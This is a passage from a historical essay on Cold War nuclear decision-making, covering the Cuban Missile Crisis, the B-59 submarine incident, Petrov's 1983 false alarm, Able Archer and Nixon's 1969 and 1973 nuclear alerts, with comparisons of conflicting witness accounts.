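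Historians disagree about who restrained Khrushchev that night. The Wilson Center Digital Archive credits Malinovsky's suggestion to wait. Fursenko, in *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962*, credits Mikoyan with calming Khrushchev and discrediting Malinovsky. Malin listed Mikoyan among the speakers on this item but recorded none of his words, so the notes cannot settle the matter. In either version, Khrushchev raised the use of nuclear weapons and a colleague helped talk him out of it, whereas the Presidium had failed to restrain him in May.

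The ban on using nuclear weapons could work only if officers thousands of miles away obeyed it. On 27 October some of them shot down an American U-2 without asking Moscow. No invasion came, so they never had to choose between obeying the ban and losing a battle.

When the Presidium met again on the morning of the 23rd, it recalled the ships that were still far from Cuba, including those carrying the longest-range missiles. It let the *Aleksandrovsk*, which carried 68 nuclear warheads, head for the nearest Cuban port.

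### The retreat

On 25 October Khrushchev told the Presidium that they might have to dismantle the missiles. This would not be capitulation, he said, "because if we fire, they will also fire". In return he wanted an American pledge not to attack Cuba. To cover the retreat, he joked that Kennedy was like a novice bear hunter who takes a wooden knife to clean his trousers. According to the notes of the meeting in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, every member supported him. In a letter to Kennedy the next day, he credited him with some sense of responsibility (*Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, 1962).

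By 27 October Khrushchev had decided that the Americans would probably not invade after all, and he demanded more. He still told the Presidium that "we should not be obstinate", but thought the Soviet Union would win if the Americans also gave up their bases in Turkey and Pakistan. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive, all his colleagues agreed again. He dictated the new letter during the meeting, and the Presidium ordered Moscow radio to broadcast it that afternoon. By then the demand no longer included Pakistan. Broadcasting the letter got it to Washington quickly, but making the demand about Turkey public also made a settlement harder.

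Castro, meanwhile, was expecting an invasion. At two in the morning on 27 October, Havana time, he arranged to visit the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, and he stayed until seven, dictating a letter to Khrushchev over and over. Alekseev (1962) cabled Moscow that Castro thought an attack almost inevitable within 24 to 72 hours. Alekseev could not follow Castro's intricate phrases and asked whether he wanted the Soviet Union to launch a nuclear strike first. A week later, in *Ciphered Telegram from Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to the Central Committee*, Alekseev (1962) reported that Castro did not want to put it so directly, but said that if the Americans attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union should wipe them out without waiting for them to strike it first.

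Khrushchev read this as a proposal to start a nuclear war. Castro protested when he saw the reply. Alekseev (1962), *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, reports his explanation that he had meant a strike only after an attack on Cuba, when Soviet soldiers would be dying alongside Cubans. The distinction is real, but it would have done little to reassure Khrushchev, because Castro had put the chance of avoiding an attack at five per cent, and under his proposal even an American invasion with conventional weapons would have led to a Soviet nuclear strike on the United States.

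Khrushchev had proposed the retreat two days before Castro wrote his letter, so the letter did not cause it. The letter may have hurried him, along with the loss of one U-2 over Cuba and the appearance of another over Soviet territory. His recorded anger dates from 30 October, after the decision. In Khrushchev (1962), *Notes of N.S. Khrushchev [on a Letter to Fidel Castro]*, a phrase about "temporary insanity or witlessness" follows his complaint about Castro. Radchenko and Zubok take the phrase as his verdict on the letter, but in the published translation it could also refer to what the Cubans were saying about his acceptance of Kennedy's terms.

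On 28 October Khrushchev told the Presidium that he had ordered retaliation if the Americans attacked, and that the Soviet Union would dismantle the missiles. He dictated the letters to Kennedy and Castro himself. In Malin's notes, held by the Wilson Center Digital Archive, the ambassador's report of Robert Kennedy's private assurance about Turkey appears only later in the day's session. If the notes follow the order of events, Khrushchev decided to withdraw the missiles before the Presidium took up that assurance. Khrushchev claimed to have consulted Castro on the basis of the letter of 27 October, but Castro did not accept this as consultation. Mikoyan, who had foreseen much of the trouble, then had to go to Havana to calm the Cubans. *Dismayed by the Actions of the Soviet Union* (Zubok, 1995) dates these talks to 3–12 November.

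### Could the Presidium have refused him?

The same authority let Khrushchev start the crisis and end it. In May he could ignore Mikoyan, and in October he could abandon his own policy within days without defeating a faction committed to it. His intentions had changed less than his behaviour suggests. He had hoped to frighten the Americans without fighting them, so the missiles no longer served his purpose when war became likely. He was also unusually quick to describe a retreat as a success, which made retreating easier.

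By the replacement test, Khrushchev deserves more blame for starting the crisis than credit for ending it. There is no sign that anyone else in the leadership had thought of sending missiles to Cuba, and Mikoyan would have been very unlikely to send them. Frol Kozlov or Leonid Brezhnev, two of the more likely successors, might well have settled for sending troops and signing a treaty. In October, most Soviet leaders would have had strong reasons to withdraw the missiles, since the Americans had far larger forces around Cuba and many more nuclear weapons. But a new or weaker leader might have taken longer to withdraw them, and on 27 October even a day's delay would have mattered.

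The Presidium had the formal power to refuse its leader. A majority had tried to remove Khrushchev in 1957, but he appealed to the larger Central Committee, won, and drove out his main opponents. The men around him in 1962 had seen what happened to those who lost, so their unanimous approval of the missile plan in May looks more like compliance than groupthink. Fifteen leaders signed the plan beneath his signature, and Radchenko and Zubok think he wanted to ensure that none of them could disown it if it failed.

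Some of the Presidium members who had approved the missile plan later disowned it. When the Presidium removed Khrushchev in October 1964, a draft indictment accused him of bringing the world to the brink of nuclear war over Cuba and then having to accept American terms. The draft is associated with Dmitry Polyansky, who had approved the plan in 1962. Nobody read it to the Central Committee, which instead heard a milder report from Mikhail Suslov. Most of the complaints concerned farming, the reorganisation of the party and Khrushchev's habit of deciding things alone. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, condemned "hare-brained scheming" without naming him. The charge about Cuba was fair, but it also applied to the people making it, and they made it two years too late to affect the decision.

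If the Presidium had felt free to refuse Khrushchev in May, it could have made him answer Mikoyan's question about what Moscow would do after an American air strike. It could also have sent someone who understood missiles to check the sites. Either step might have stopped the deployment or led Moscow to replace it with a public treaty and conventional troops.

Under a veto rule, by which one member's refusal is enough to stop an action, Mikoyan could have blocked sending the missiles to Cuba. But in October a single hardliner could have used the same rule to block their withdrawal, much as three members of Japan's war council had held up surrender in August 1945. A veto would have been safest if it had applied to sending the missiles but not to withdrawing them.

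## Officers who did not escalate: submarine B-59 in 1962 and the war scare of 1983

Malinovsky's ban on using nuclear weapons did not cover the nuclear torpedoes on four Soviet submarines near Cuba. On the evening of 27 October 1962 one of them, B-59, surfaced among American warships, and its captain may have come close to firing his nuclear torpedo. This is probably the best-known near miss of the nuclear age. Two more occurred in the autumn of 1983. In one, a Soviet officer judged a missile warning to be false, and in the other, an American general advised against raising the alert. These officers ranked far below the heads of government, and historians disagree about how close any of the episodes came to war.

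### The hunt for B-59

The four diesel submarines left northern Russia on 1 October, bound for the Cuban port of Mariel. Each carried 22 torpedoes, one of them nuclear. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) puts the nuclear torpedo's yield at about that of the Hiroshima bomb. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, sailed on B-59 with its captain, Valentin Savitsky.

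The boats were not suited to tropical water. In *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Arkhipov (1997) recalled temperatures of 50°C in the compartments and up to 65°C around the diesel engines. Carbon dioxide reached several times its normal level, drinking water ran short and many sailors fainted. Radio contact with headquarters was unreliable, so the officers followed the crisis through fragments of American public broadcasts. They did not learn how near war had seemed until they got home, where an admiral told them, "We did not even expect you to come back alive."

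The American navy had orders to make the submarines surface and identify themselves, but not to attack them. According to the National Security Archive (2012), the signal to surface was four or five harmless explosive charges, and the State Department described it to the Soviet Foreign Ministry on 24 October. Soviet commanders later said they never received the message. According to Peace News, the message reached B-59 before the submarine dived on 25 October, but the commanders' testimony is stronger evidence.

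The charges did not always sound harmless either. John Peterson, a lieutenant on the destroyer *Beale*, told a conference in Havana in 2002 that his crew resented having to use practice charges and packed hand grenades into toilet-roll tubes. The tubes held the firing mechanism down until the cardboard fell apart near the submarine's hull.

The *Beale*'s log shows B-59 surfacing on the evening of 27 October, local time. The submarine's batteries were flat. Arkhipov counted an aircraft carrier and nine destroyers around it. Aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres above the bridge with searchlights on, and he said they fired more than 300 cannon shells.

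### What the witnesses said

Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-interception team on B-59, placed the most dangerous moment before the submarine surfaced. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes about four hours of explosions close to the hull. Savitsky, exhausted and unable to reach the General Staff, ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He shouted that war might already have started and that "we will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the deputy political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

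In his only public account, a 1997 talk in Moscow, Arkhipov placed the danger after the submarine surfaced. A searchlight blinded the men on the bridge just before an aircraft opened fire, and for a moment the captain could not understand what was happening. When he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov said the captain could instead have ordered an emergency dive and concluded that he was at war. Arkhipov did not mention an order to ready the nuclear torpedo or his own role.

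The National Security Archive (2022) treats this talk as implicit confirmation that Savitsky nearly used the weapon. That is a generous reading, since Arkhipov described only what might have happened, but he had a motive to say less than he knew. A Moscow newspaper had published a version of Orlov's story in 1995, and Arkhipov opened his talk by denouncing the article as an attempt to defame Soviet commanders.

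Ryurik Ketov gave a fuller version in 2012 to Svetlana Savranskaya, who directs the Archive's Russian programmes. He said that Savitsky, on the bridge, thought the war had begun and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo. A signalling officer with his equipment blocked the narrow ladder, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. In Ketov's account, the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Ketov commanded a different submarine, so he was repeating what he had heard.

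On B-59, Anatoly Leonenko was in charge of a torpedo unit and Viktor Mikhailov was in charge of navigation. The historian Serhii Plokhy drew on their memories, which Peace News summarises. Both agree with Orlov that Savitsky gave an order underwater and then changed his mind. Leonenko also describes a second order, given on the surface, with the destroyer *Cony* as the target. He says he passed it on himself, and Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* quotes his words as "Prepare the equipment for firing!" If Leonenko is right, Ketov was wrong about how far the order got.

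| Witness | Where he was | When Savitsky gave the order | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vadim Orlov | Aboard B-59 | Underwater | He calmed down and consulted Arkhipov and Maslennikov |
| Arkhipov | On the bridge of B-59 | Mentions no order | He saw that the aircraft was firing past the submarine |
| Ryurik Ketov | On another submarine, B-4 | After surfacing | Arkhipov noticed that the Americans were signalling |
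| Leonenko and Mikhailov | Aboard B-59, below the bridge | Underwater; Leonenko adds a second order after surfacing | He changed his mind the first time; Arkhipov stopped him the second time |

Gary Slaughter, who operated the signal lamp on the American destroyer *Cony*, recalls in Task & Purpose that an aircraft dropped flash devices to light its photographs. B-59 then turned until its forward torpedo tubes pointed at the *Cony*. Commander William Morgan, the *Cony*'s captain, told Slaughter to signal an apology. Savitsky acknowledged it, and the submarine turned back to the east. Slaughter could not hear what Savitsky ordered, and no American at the scene knew about the nuclear torpedo.

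Everyone who describes an order agrees that it concerned the nuclear torpedo and that Savitsky withdrew it or let it lapse. They disagree about when he gave it, whether it reached the torpedo crew and what changed his mind. Leonenko describes two orders, which would reconcile most of the versions, but Orlov's published account has only one. The National Security Archive lists Orlov among those who confirm that Savitsky ordered a dive, although Orlov's account contains no such dive. In 2002 Burr and Blanton reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order. Ketov, one of those commanders, described the order in detail ten years later. He may have learned more in the meantime or absorbed a story that was by then famous.

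### The three-man vote

None of these witnesses describes a vote. In the popular version, the three senior officers had to agree before anyone could fire, and Arkhipov saved the world by voting no when Savitsky and Maslennikov were in favour. But Orlov wrote only that Savitsky consulted the other two, and Arms Control Wonk's reviewer points out that Plokhy does not confirm a vote either.

Savranskaya has said that two other officers would have had to confirm an order to launch, but the rules are uncertain. The National Security Archive reports oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if the Americans attacked and holed the hull. The written instructions that Arkhipov quoted let a captain use conventional weapons if he came under armed attack. On another of the submarines, B-130, the officer guarding the nuclear torpedo told his captain that he could not arm it without permission from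 headquarters. B-59 may well have had a veto rule, but nobody describes Savitsky asking for consent.

The case of B-130 also suggests that a captain could order a torpedo prepared without intending to fire it. Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered torpedoes prepared, including the nuclear one, while American destroyers were dropping charges on him. According to Burr and Blanton, he wanted to impress his political officer. He then told his subordinates that he had no intention of firing, "because we would go up with it if we did". Savitsky sounds much more serious in Orlov's account, but he may only have been venting his anger. Orlov thought that an accident was a greater danger than an unauthorised launch.

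### What the Soviet files leave out

In December 1962 the submarine commanders drafted a report for their superiors in Moscow, and Arkhipov probably wrote most of it. The report describes how aggressively the Americans pursued the submarines but does not mention an incident on B-59. The National Security Archive infers that the commanders meant to keep the incident secret. They had good reason to, since a captain who called for a nuclear torpedo without orders could expect severe punishment. But the report would look the same if nothing worth reporting had happened, so the omission is weak evidence for either view.

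Radchenko hoped that the Defence Ministry documents released in 2022 would settle the question. He told Meduza in *Closer now than ever* (2024) that they contained nothing about Arkhipov, "which in itself doesn't prove anything". Judging by the Wilson Center's description, the release mainly concerned the planning of the deployment and the Soviet troops in Cuba, so a quarrel on a submarine would be unlikely to appear there. If the commanders hid the incident from their superiors, it may be missing from the naval files too.

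Radchenko remains unconvinced because the story depends entirely on what people remembered decades later. In *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Engelsberg Ideas), he calls it "contradictory oral history" and endorses another historian's view that the chance of nuclear war from Savitsky's actions was "exceedingly small". He is right that the evidence is weak. But three men who were on B-59 remembered an order about the nuclear torpedo, so Savitsky probably gave one, though it is much less certain that he would have fired.

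Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, made the story famous at the Havana conference. Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers* quotes him as saying that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Voorhees (2023), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea*, compared nine published accounts and concluded that no one involved deserves to be credited with saving the world. He also denied that the peaceful outcome was due to luck. Martin Sherwin, in an account on a George Mason University page, calls luck the "indispensable ingredient", and Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, credits "sheer luck" more than Kennedy's wisdom.

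Both sides have a point. If Ketov and Leonenko are right, Arkhipov gained a few seconds by luck because a signaller was stuck in a hatch. But Morgan, the captain of the *Cony*, chose to send the apology. Without it, Arkhipov would have had much less to show Savitsky, so if Arkhipov deserves credit for ending the confrontation, Morgan does too.

### Petrov and the false missile warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from a new network of early-warning satellites. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board, and relations with the United States were very bad. A siren went off, and the system showed a missile launch from an American base, then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable.

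Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said he had expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also distrusted the satellite system, which he thought had entered service before it was ready. Ground radars had not picked up any missiles, but missiles would not have come within their range for several more minutes. Petrov said afterwards that he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

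Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His job was to assess the warning and report it to the headquarters of the warning system. From there it would have gone to the General Staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Like the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs, Petrov still belonged to the decision group because of what he could report. If he had called the attack real, officers above him could have waited for the radars or noticed how few missiles the warning showed. But they would have had only minutes, and a firm report from him would have made it harder to wait. His judgement removed a serious danger, but a different report would not necessarily have started a war.

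Radchenko told Meduza that he finds the evidence for this episode "a little bit unreliable" as well. It is better than the evidence for B-59 in one respect, because General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces and heard Petrov's report at the time, made the false alarm public in the 1990s. That confirms what happened, but only Petrov could explain his reasoning. He believed that the officers on other shifts, who unlike him were purely military men, would have passed the warning on as real. His belief is the only direct evidence here for the replacement test, which is meant to assess his own importance.

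### Perroots and Able Archer

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of a surprise attack, under a programme that made Western first-strike plans the "main objective" of agents' reporting (National Security Archive, 2018). During the exercise the Soviet Union put some of its air units in East Germany and Poland on higher alert.

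General Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the American air forces in Europe, noticed signs of this activity. His commander, General Billy Minter, asked him whether American forces should raise their own alert in response. Perroots said the evidence did not justify it, and Minter left the alert as it was. The exercise ended as planned.

Perroots later became much less comfortable with his advice. After the exercise, reports arrived that the Soviet air units had prepared to use nuclear weapons. In a January 1989 letter, which the State Department published in 2021, he wrote that he did not know what he would have recommended if he had known this at the time. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviewed the episode in 1990, judged that he had made the right choice, but on instinct. Nobody had warned officers in Europe that Soviet leaders might truly fear an attack.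 The board's report remained secret until 2015.

The board also thought that American intelligence had been too quick to dismiss the Soviet alert. In a 1984 intelligence estimate, quoted in an article that History News Network excerpts, Fritz Ermarth had argued that Moscow would have alerted far more than "selected air units" if it had expected NATO to attack. He later said that the United States could tell whether the Warsaw Pact countries were really preparing for war or "just rattling their pots and pans". The National Security Archive rejects the idea that this was a "non crisis" and considers the confrontation an example of how the arms race puts both sides on a hair trigger.

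The sceptics probably have the better case about November itself. A standing order to look for signs of a first strike is evidence of lasting fear, not of a belief that a strike was about to begin, and the alert was limited. But the estimate's reasoning isn't conclusive, because leaders who were afraid of provoking an attack might also have kept their preparations small.

A higher American alert would have given Soviet commanders a real change in American forces to explain, as well as a simulated one. They might have responded by raising their own alert further, though nobody can show that the American alert would have led to war. Perroots avoided that risk, partly because he did not know how far the Soviets had already gone, and he might have been less restrained with better information.

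### How much depended on the individual?

Two other Soviet submarines, B-36 and B-130, offer a rough comparison for B-59. The Americans also forced them to the surface, and both had nuclear torpedoes on board and worn-out crews. Neither fired, even though Arkhipov was not aboard. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that conditions at sea might have led captains to contemplate nuclear use more than once, so B-59 may not have been unique. But Arkhipov was not the only source of restraint. Soviet captains were highly disciplined, and firing a nuclear torpedo at a nearby ship would probably have killed them too. Arkhipov may still have been indispensable on B-59, because Savitsky seems to have been closer to losing control than the other captains were.

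Officers acting on their own judgement could also make matters worse, as those who shot down the U-2 over Cuba did earlier that day. They had the same leaders as Arkhipov and had grown up in much the same political culture. Arkhipov's example is therefore a poor argument for leaving more decisions to the officer at the scene.

Arkhipov and Petrov are famous partly because they turned out to be right. On the morning of 7 December 1941, radar operators in Hawaii reported a large formation of aircraft. The lieutenant who took the call assumed they were American bombers due that morning and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to Pearl Harbor. Petrov also doubted a warning on incomplete evidence, and if he had been wrong, his government would have lost several minutes in which to respond to an attack. A collection of near misses leaves out cases like the lieutenant's,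 so it makes doubting a warning look safer than it is.

Near misses are equally difficult to turn into odds. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's model of the probability of nuclear war draws on 60 historical incidents, including B-59, which help to identify the ways a war could begin. To estimate how likely B-59 was to start a nuclear war, one would have to know the chances that Savitsky would persist, that his officers would obey, that the torpedo would work, that the Americans would answer with nuclear weapons and that neither government would then stop. Even if each step had a 50 per cent chance once the one before it had happened, the chance of a full nuclear war would be about three per cent. Nobody knows the real figures, and Radchenko objects in Engelsberg Ideas that nobody can put a number on something that did not happen. His objection is too strict, because people can reasonably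 judge one situation more dangerous than another. But the witnesses to B-59 disagree even about whether the first order reached the torpedo crew, so any precise figure would depend mostly on the assumptions of whoever calculated it.

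## Nixon's nuclear alerts of 1969 and 1973

Perroots advised against a higher alert in 1983. Twice in the previous 14 years, under Richard Nixon, the United States had raised the readiness of its nuclear forces so that Moscow would notice. In October 1969 Nixon ordered a secret alert to act on his own idea about bargaining. In October 1973 his advisers ordered an alert while he was in bed.

The American military grades its readiness from DEFCON 5, for normal peacetime, to DEFCON 1, for imminent or actual war. The 1973 alert raised readiness to DEFCON 3, which the news agency JTA describes as the highest level available in peacetime. The 1969 alert did not change the DEFCON level.

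### The "madman" idea

Nixon believed that adversaries would give way if they thought he might do something excessive. National Security Archive (2023) traces the idea to Eisenhower, whose vice-president Nixon had been. Eisenhower was convinced that he had helped end the Korean War in 1953 by warning China, through the Indian prime minister, that he would use nuclear weapons. When he told President Johnson this in 1965, a State Department official searched the files and found no record of such a specific warning. The secretary of state's notes from 1953 mentioned only "stronger" military exertion. Nixon's theory therefore rested partly on a nuclear warning that may never have been given.

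In 1969 Nixon wanted to frighten the Soviet Union into pressing its ally North Vietnam, which it armed, to compromise in the peace talks. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, said in 1972 that Nixon's strategy was to "push so many chips into the pot" that the other side would think "we might be 'crazy'".

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, was sceptical from the start. In February 1969 he passed on a list of real or feigned escalations, one of them nuclear, but wrote that the disadvantages impressed him more than the possible gains. In April he had "serious reservations" about a plan to practise laying mines so that North Vietnam would expect a blockade. Nixon and Kissinger went ahead, and North Vietnam made no concessions. In July Nixon warned its leaders that he would take "measures of great consequence and force" unless the talks succeeded by 1 November.

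Kissinger's staff planned a bombing and mining offensive to follow the deadline. According to Burr and Kimball (2015), a September version of the plan included nuclear strikes on mountain passes into Laos and on railways to China. On 8 October Laird sent Nixon a severe critique of a similar plan by the Joint Chiefs, warning that the United States might lose more than 100 bombers in five days without a decisive result. Nixon also worried about the huge anti-war demonstrations due in October and November. He dropped the offensive and ordered a nuclear alert instead.

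Nixon therefore faced some checks. Laird and the protesters probably helped to stop the offensive, which everyone would have seen. The protesters did not know about the alert, so they could not object to it.

### The secret alert of October 1969

Kissinger asked for military measures showing that the United States was "getting ready for any eventuality on or about 1 November". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Increased Readiness Posture* (1969) ordered the nuclear bomber force to take actions that were "discernible to the Soviets" but not threatening.

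On 13 October the bombers stopped their training flights, and more of them went on ground alert. Over the next two weeks the navy kept as many missile submarines at sea as it could, moved ships into the Gulf of Aden and shadowed Soviet merchant ships bound for North Vietnam. The land-based missiles were always on high alert, so they were of little use for a show of force and took no part.

From 27 to 30 October, B-52 bombers flew with nuclear weapons on board. Suri's *Richard Nixon's Secret Plan to Bring Peace to Vietnam* describes 18 of them racing towards the Soviet border, but the order cited in Burr and Kimball's *Nixon's Nuclear Ploy* (2002) was to circle over eastern Alaska.

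Very few people knew the purpose of the operation. Kissinger told H. R. Haldeman, Nixon's chief of staff, that he was trying to "jar" the Soviets and North Vietnamese, but the commanders carrying it out had to guess. On 6 November General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, complained to Laird that he could not measure the operation's success because its objectives were "unknown", and suggested that the two of them be told next time. Wheeler had seen the reference to 1 November, so he could have suspected a link with Vietnam, but a suspicion gave him little basis for deciding which risks were worth taking.

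The alert also nearly coincided with a worldwide exercise in which commanders practised using nuclear weapons. A Defense Intelligence Agency official warned that the Soviets might intercept a practice message while watching real forces prepare, which "could cause a hazardous situation". Laird wanted to postpone the alert, but Kissinger refused, so Laird confined the exercise to officials in Washington. The planners also rejected extra reconnaissance flights near the Soviet Union because they might cause an incident. The planners did not know the alert's purpose, so although they could make it safer, they could not judge whether it was worth carrying out.

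The White House also didn't fully control what its forces did. Sagan and Suri (2003), in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, found that officials and commanders resisted or ignored some orders and carried out others more vigorously when it suited their organisations. People who didn't know what the signal to Moscow was supposed to mean therefore helped shape it.

The Soviet navy observed the American ships in the Gulf of Aden, but the CIA reported on 27 October that the Soviets showed no sign of "acute concern". Much of the American intelligence on the Soviet reaction remains secret, and historians have found no mention of the alert in Soviet memoirs. When Dobrynin, still the Soviet ambassador, asked to see Nixon during the alert, Kissinger hoped for a "big break" on Vietnam. It did not come, and Burr and Kimball conclude that the alert had no effect on Soviet or North Vietnamese policy.

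The purpose of the 1969 alert remains disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record found "no definitive explanation". Besides Vietnam, the historians suggest that Nixon may have wanted to deter a Soviet attack on China, which American intelligence thought possible that year. Haldeman's diary and the November deadline make Vietnam the more likely explanation. But if historians cannot be sure after reading the American files, Soviet analysts had little chance of working it out in 1969. Nixon had given the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, one hint. In late September, by arrangement, he telephoned Kissinger during Kissinger's meeting with Dobrynin, to let Dobrynin know that the "train had just left the station" on Vietnam.

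The plan was also self-defeating, because Nixon needed to alarm the Soviets to seem capable of anything, but his officials had instructions not to threaten them. The resulting exercises were orderly and gave little impression of a madman.

Hubert Humphrey, who narrowly lost the 1968 election to Nixon, would probably not have ordered the 1969 alert. Many Republicans believed that Eisenhower's nuclear threats had worked, but few of them would have based a secret worldwide operation on that belief. Kissinger shares the responsibility, because he had proposed a higher nuclear alert that summer as part of the planned offensive.

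### Brezhnev's letter and the absent president

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Two weeks later, with Israel winning, Kissinger, by now secretary of state as well as national security adviser, flew to Moscow and agreed a ceasefire with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. On his way home he stopped in Tel Aviv and told the Israelis that Washington would not protest violently if they kept fighting through the night. He expected a delay of a few hours. Instead the Israelis surrounded an Egyptian army of 20,000 men.

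Nixon was meanwhile fighting to keep his presidency. On 20 October he had the prosecutor investigating Watergate fired, and the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than fire him. Calls for impeachment grew. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, reports that Nixon was said to be drinking heavily. On the evening of the 24th he telephoned Kissinger, who had never heard him so agitated, and said of his enemies, "I may physically die."

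At 9:35 that night Dobrynin read Kissinger a letter in which Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops enforce the ceasefire together. If the Americans refused, Brezhnev wrote, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Kissinger told Alexander Haig, who had succeeded Haldeman as chief of staff, that they would have to "go to the mat", and asked whether to wake the president. Haig said no. When Kissinger asked again before the meeting, Haig ignored the question, though he insisted that Nixon had to be "a part of everything you are doing". Haig also asked him to hold the meeting at the White House instead of the State Department, which made it look more like the president's meeting.

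Seven officials met there at about 10:40 p.m.:

- Kissinger;
- Haig;
- James Schlesinger, the secretary of defence;
- Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs;
- William Colby, the director of the CIA;
- Brent Scowcroft, Kissinger's deputy;
- Commander Jonathan Howe, Kissinger's military assistant.

One of Kissinger's staff later joked that the main participants in the 1973 decision were "Kissinger, Kissinger, and Schlesinger". None of the participants held elected office. The vice-president, Spiro Agnew, had resigned two weeks earlier, and Congress had not yet confirmed Gerald Ford to replace him.

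Moorer thought the Soviets might be preparing to send troops. Seven of their airborne divisions were on alert, and Moscow had suddenly halted its airlift of supplies, which could free the aircraft to carry soldiers. *Stumbling Toward Armageddon* (Radchenko, 2018) states that American intelligence had reported a ship with a nuclear cargo on its way to Egypt, though the Pentagon history does not mention this report in its account of the meeting. Kissinger believed that Moscow was exploiting Watergate and now saw Nixon as "non-functional".

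Schlesinger considered that the Soviets might feel genuinely cheated over the ceasefire. But he did not know that Kissinger had encouraged the Israelis to exceed the deadline, so he was judging Brezhnev's motives without one of the most important facts. The group took about an hour, whereas the ExComm had spent days developing rival plans in 1962. At 11:41 p.m. Moorer ordered American forces around the world to DEFCON 3. Soon afterwards the group sent another aircraft carrier into the Mediterranean, recalled 75 B-52s from Guam and told an airborne division to prepare to move.

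Nixon later claimed the decision as his own. At a press conference on 26 October he said he had ordered the alert "shortly after midnight", but it had already begun by then. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), he recalled telling Haig that they needed action, "even the shock of a military alert". Schlesinger remembered Haig leaving the meeting and returning with the president's decisions. The Pentagon history suggests that either Haig was pretending to consult Nixon or Schlesinger misremembered, and concludes that nobody sought the president's permission. The recorded telephone calls support that conclusion. The evidence that Nixon was drunk or incapable of deciding that night is much weaker, and Kissinger and Haig never woke him to find out. By 8:40 the next morning he had approved everything they had done and was well enough to brief congressional leaders.

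Kissinger had already been keeping Nixon at a distance. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003) recounts that on the first day of the war he urged Haig to keep the president in Florida to avoid "any hysterical moves". While in Moscow, Kissinger also refused to follow Nixon's instruction to seek a settlement that the two superpowers would enforce together. Nixon's absence on the 24th is more significant for this reason, because he might have found Brezhnev's offer of joint action less outrageous than Kissinger did. Still, wanting a joint settlement did not mean accepting Soviet troops in Egypt, and since Nixon had ordered the 1969 alert, he would probably have approved this one too.

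### Was the alert a measured signal?

Schlesinger explained the alert as a way of telling Moscow, "We are quite capable of reacting; don't you dare do anything." In public he called it a normal precaution and said the two countries had been "very far away from a confrontation". Kissinger thought only a shock would stop the Soviets from sending troops, who might never leave once they had arrived. The group could cancel an alert the next day but could not easily remove a Soviet army from Egypt. Its reply to Brezhnev, sent in Nixon's name at 5:40 a.m., also left room for a compromise in which both countries would send observers.

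The National Security Archive's *Kissinger Gave Green Light for Israeli Offensive Violating 1973 Cease-Fire* (2003) argues that American and Israeli decisions set off the crisis. Critics say Kissinger could have pressed Israel to stop before threatening the Soviet Union. They also say the alert was far too large. The group raised the readiness of nuclear forces worldwide to discourage a few thousand Soviet troops from flying to Egypt, when the carriers and airborne troops might have been enough.

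The group also misjudged how people would learn of the alert. Kissinger wanted to keep it quiet at home, and Moorer assured him this was possible, which amazed Schlesinger. But Kissinger heard the details on the radio the next morning. The NATO allies, apart from Britain, were furious that nobody had consulted them. Reporters asked whether the alert was meant to distract attention from Watergate. There is little evidence that it was, but the officials were hiding the president's absence, which would have made their denials harder to believe.

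Given what the group knew, a firm reply was reasonable, but a worldwide nuclear alert was much harder to justify. Nobody seems to have argued for a smaller step or for asking Dobrynin what Brezhnev meant. Kissinger later praised the group's "rare decisiveness and unity", but the group had united within an hour behind a chairman who had already announced that they must go to the mat, which is one of the things Janis warned about.

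### Why Moscow did not respond with its own alert

The Soviets detected the alert immediately. According to the Pentagon history, Brezhnev had added the threat of unilateral action to the letter himself, as a bluff, and his government had no serious plans to intervene. When some colleagues wanted to mobilise Soviet forces in response, Brezhnev refused, saying that Nixon should first "cool down" and explain the alert.

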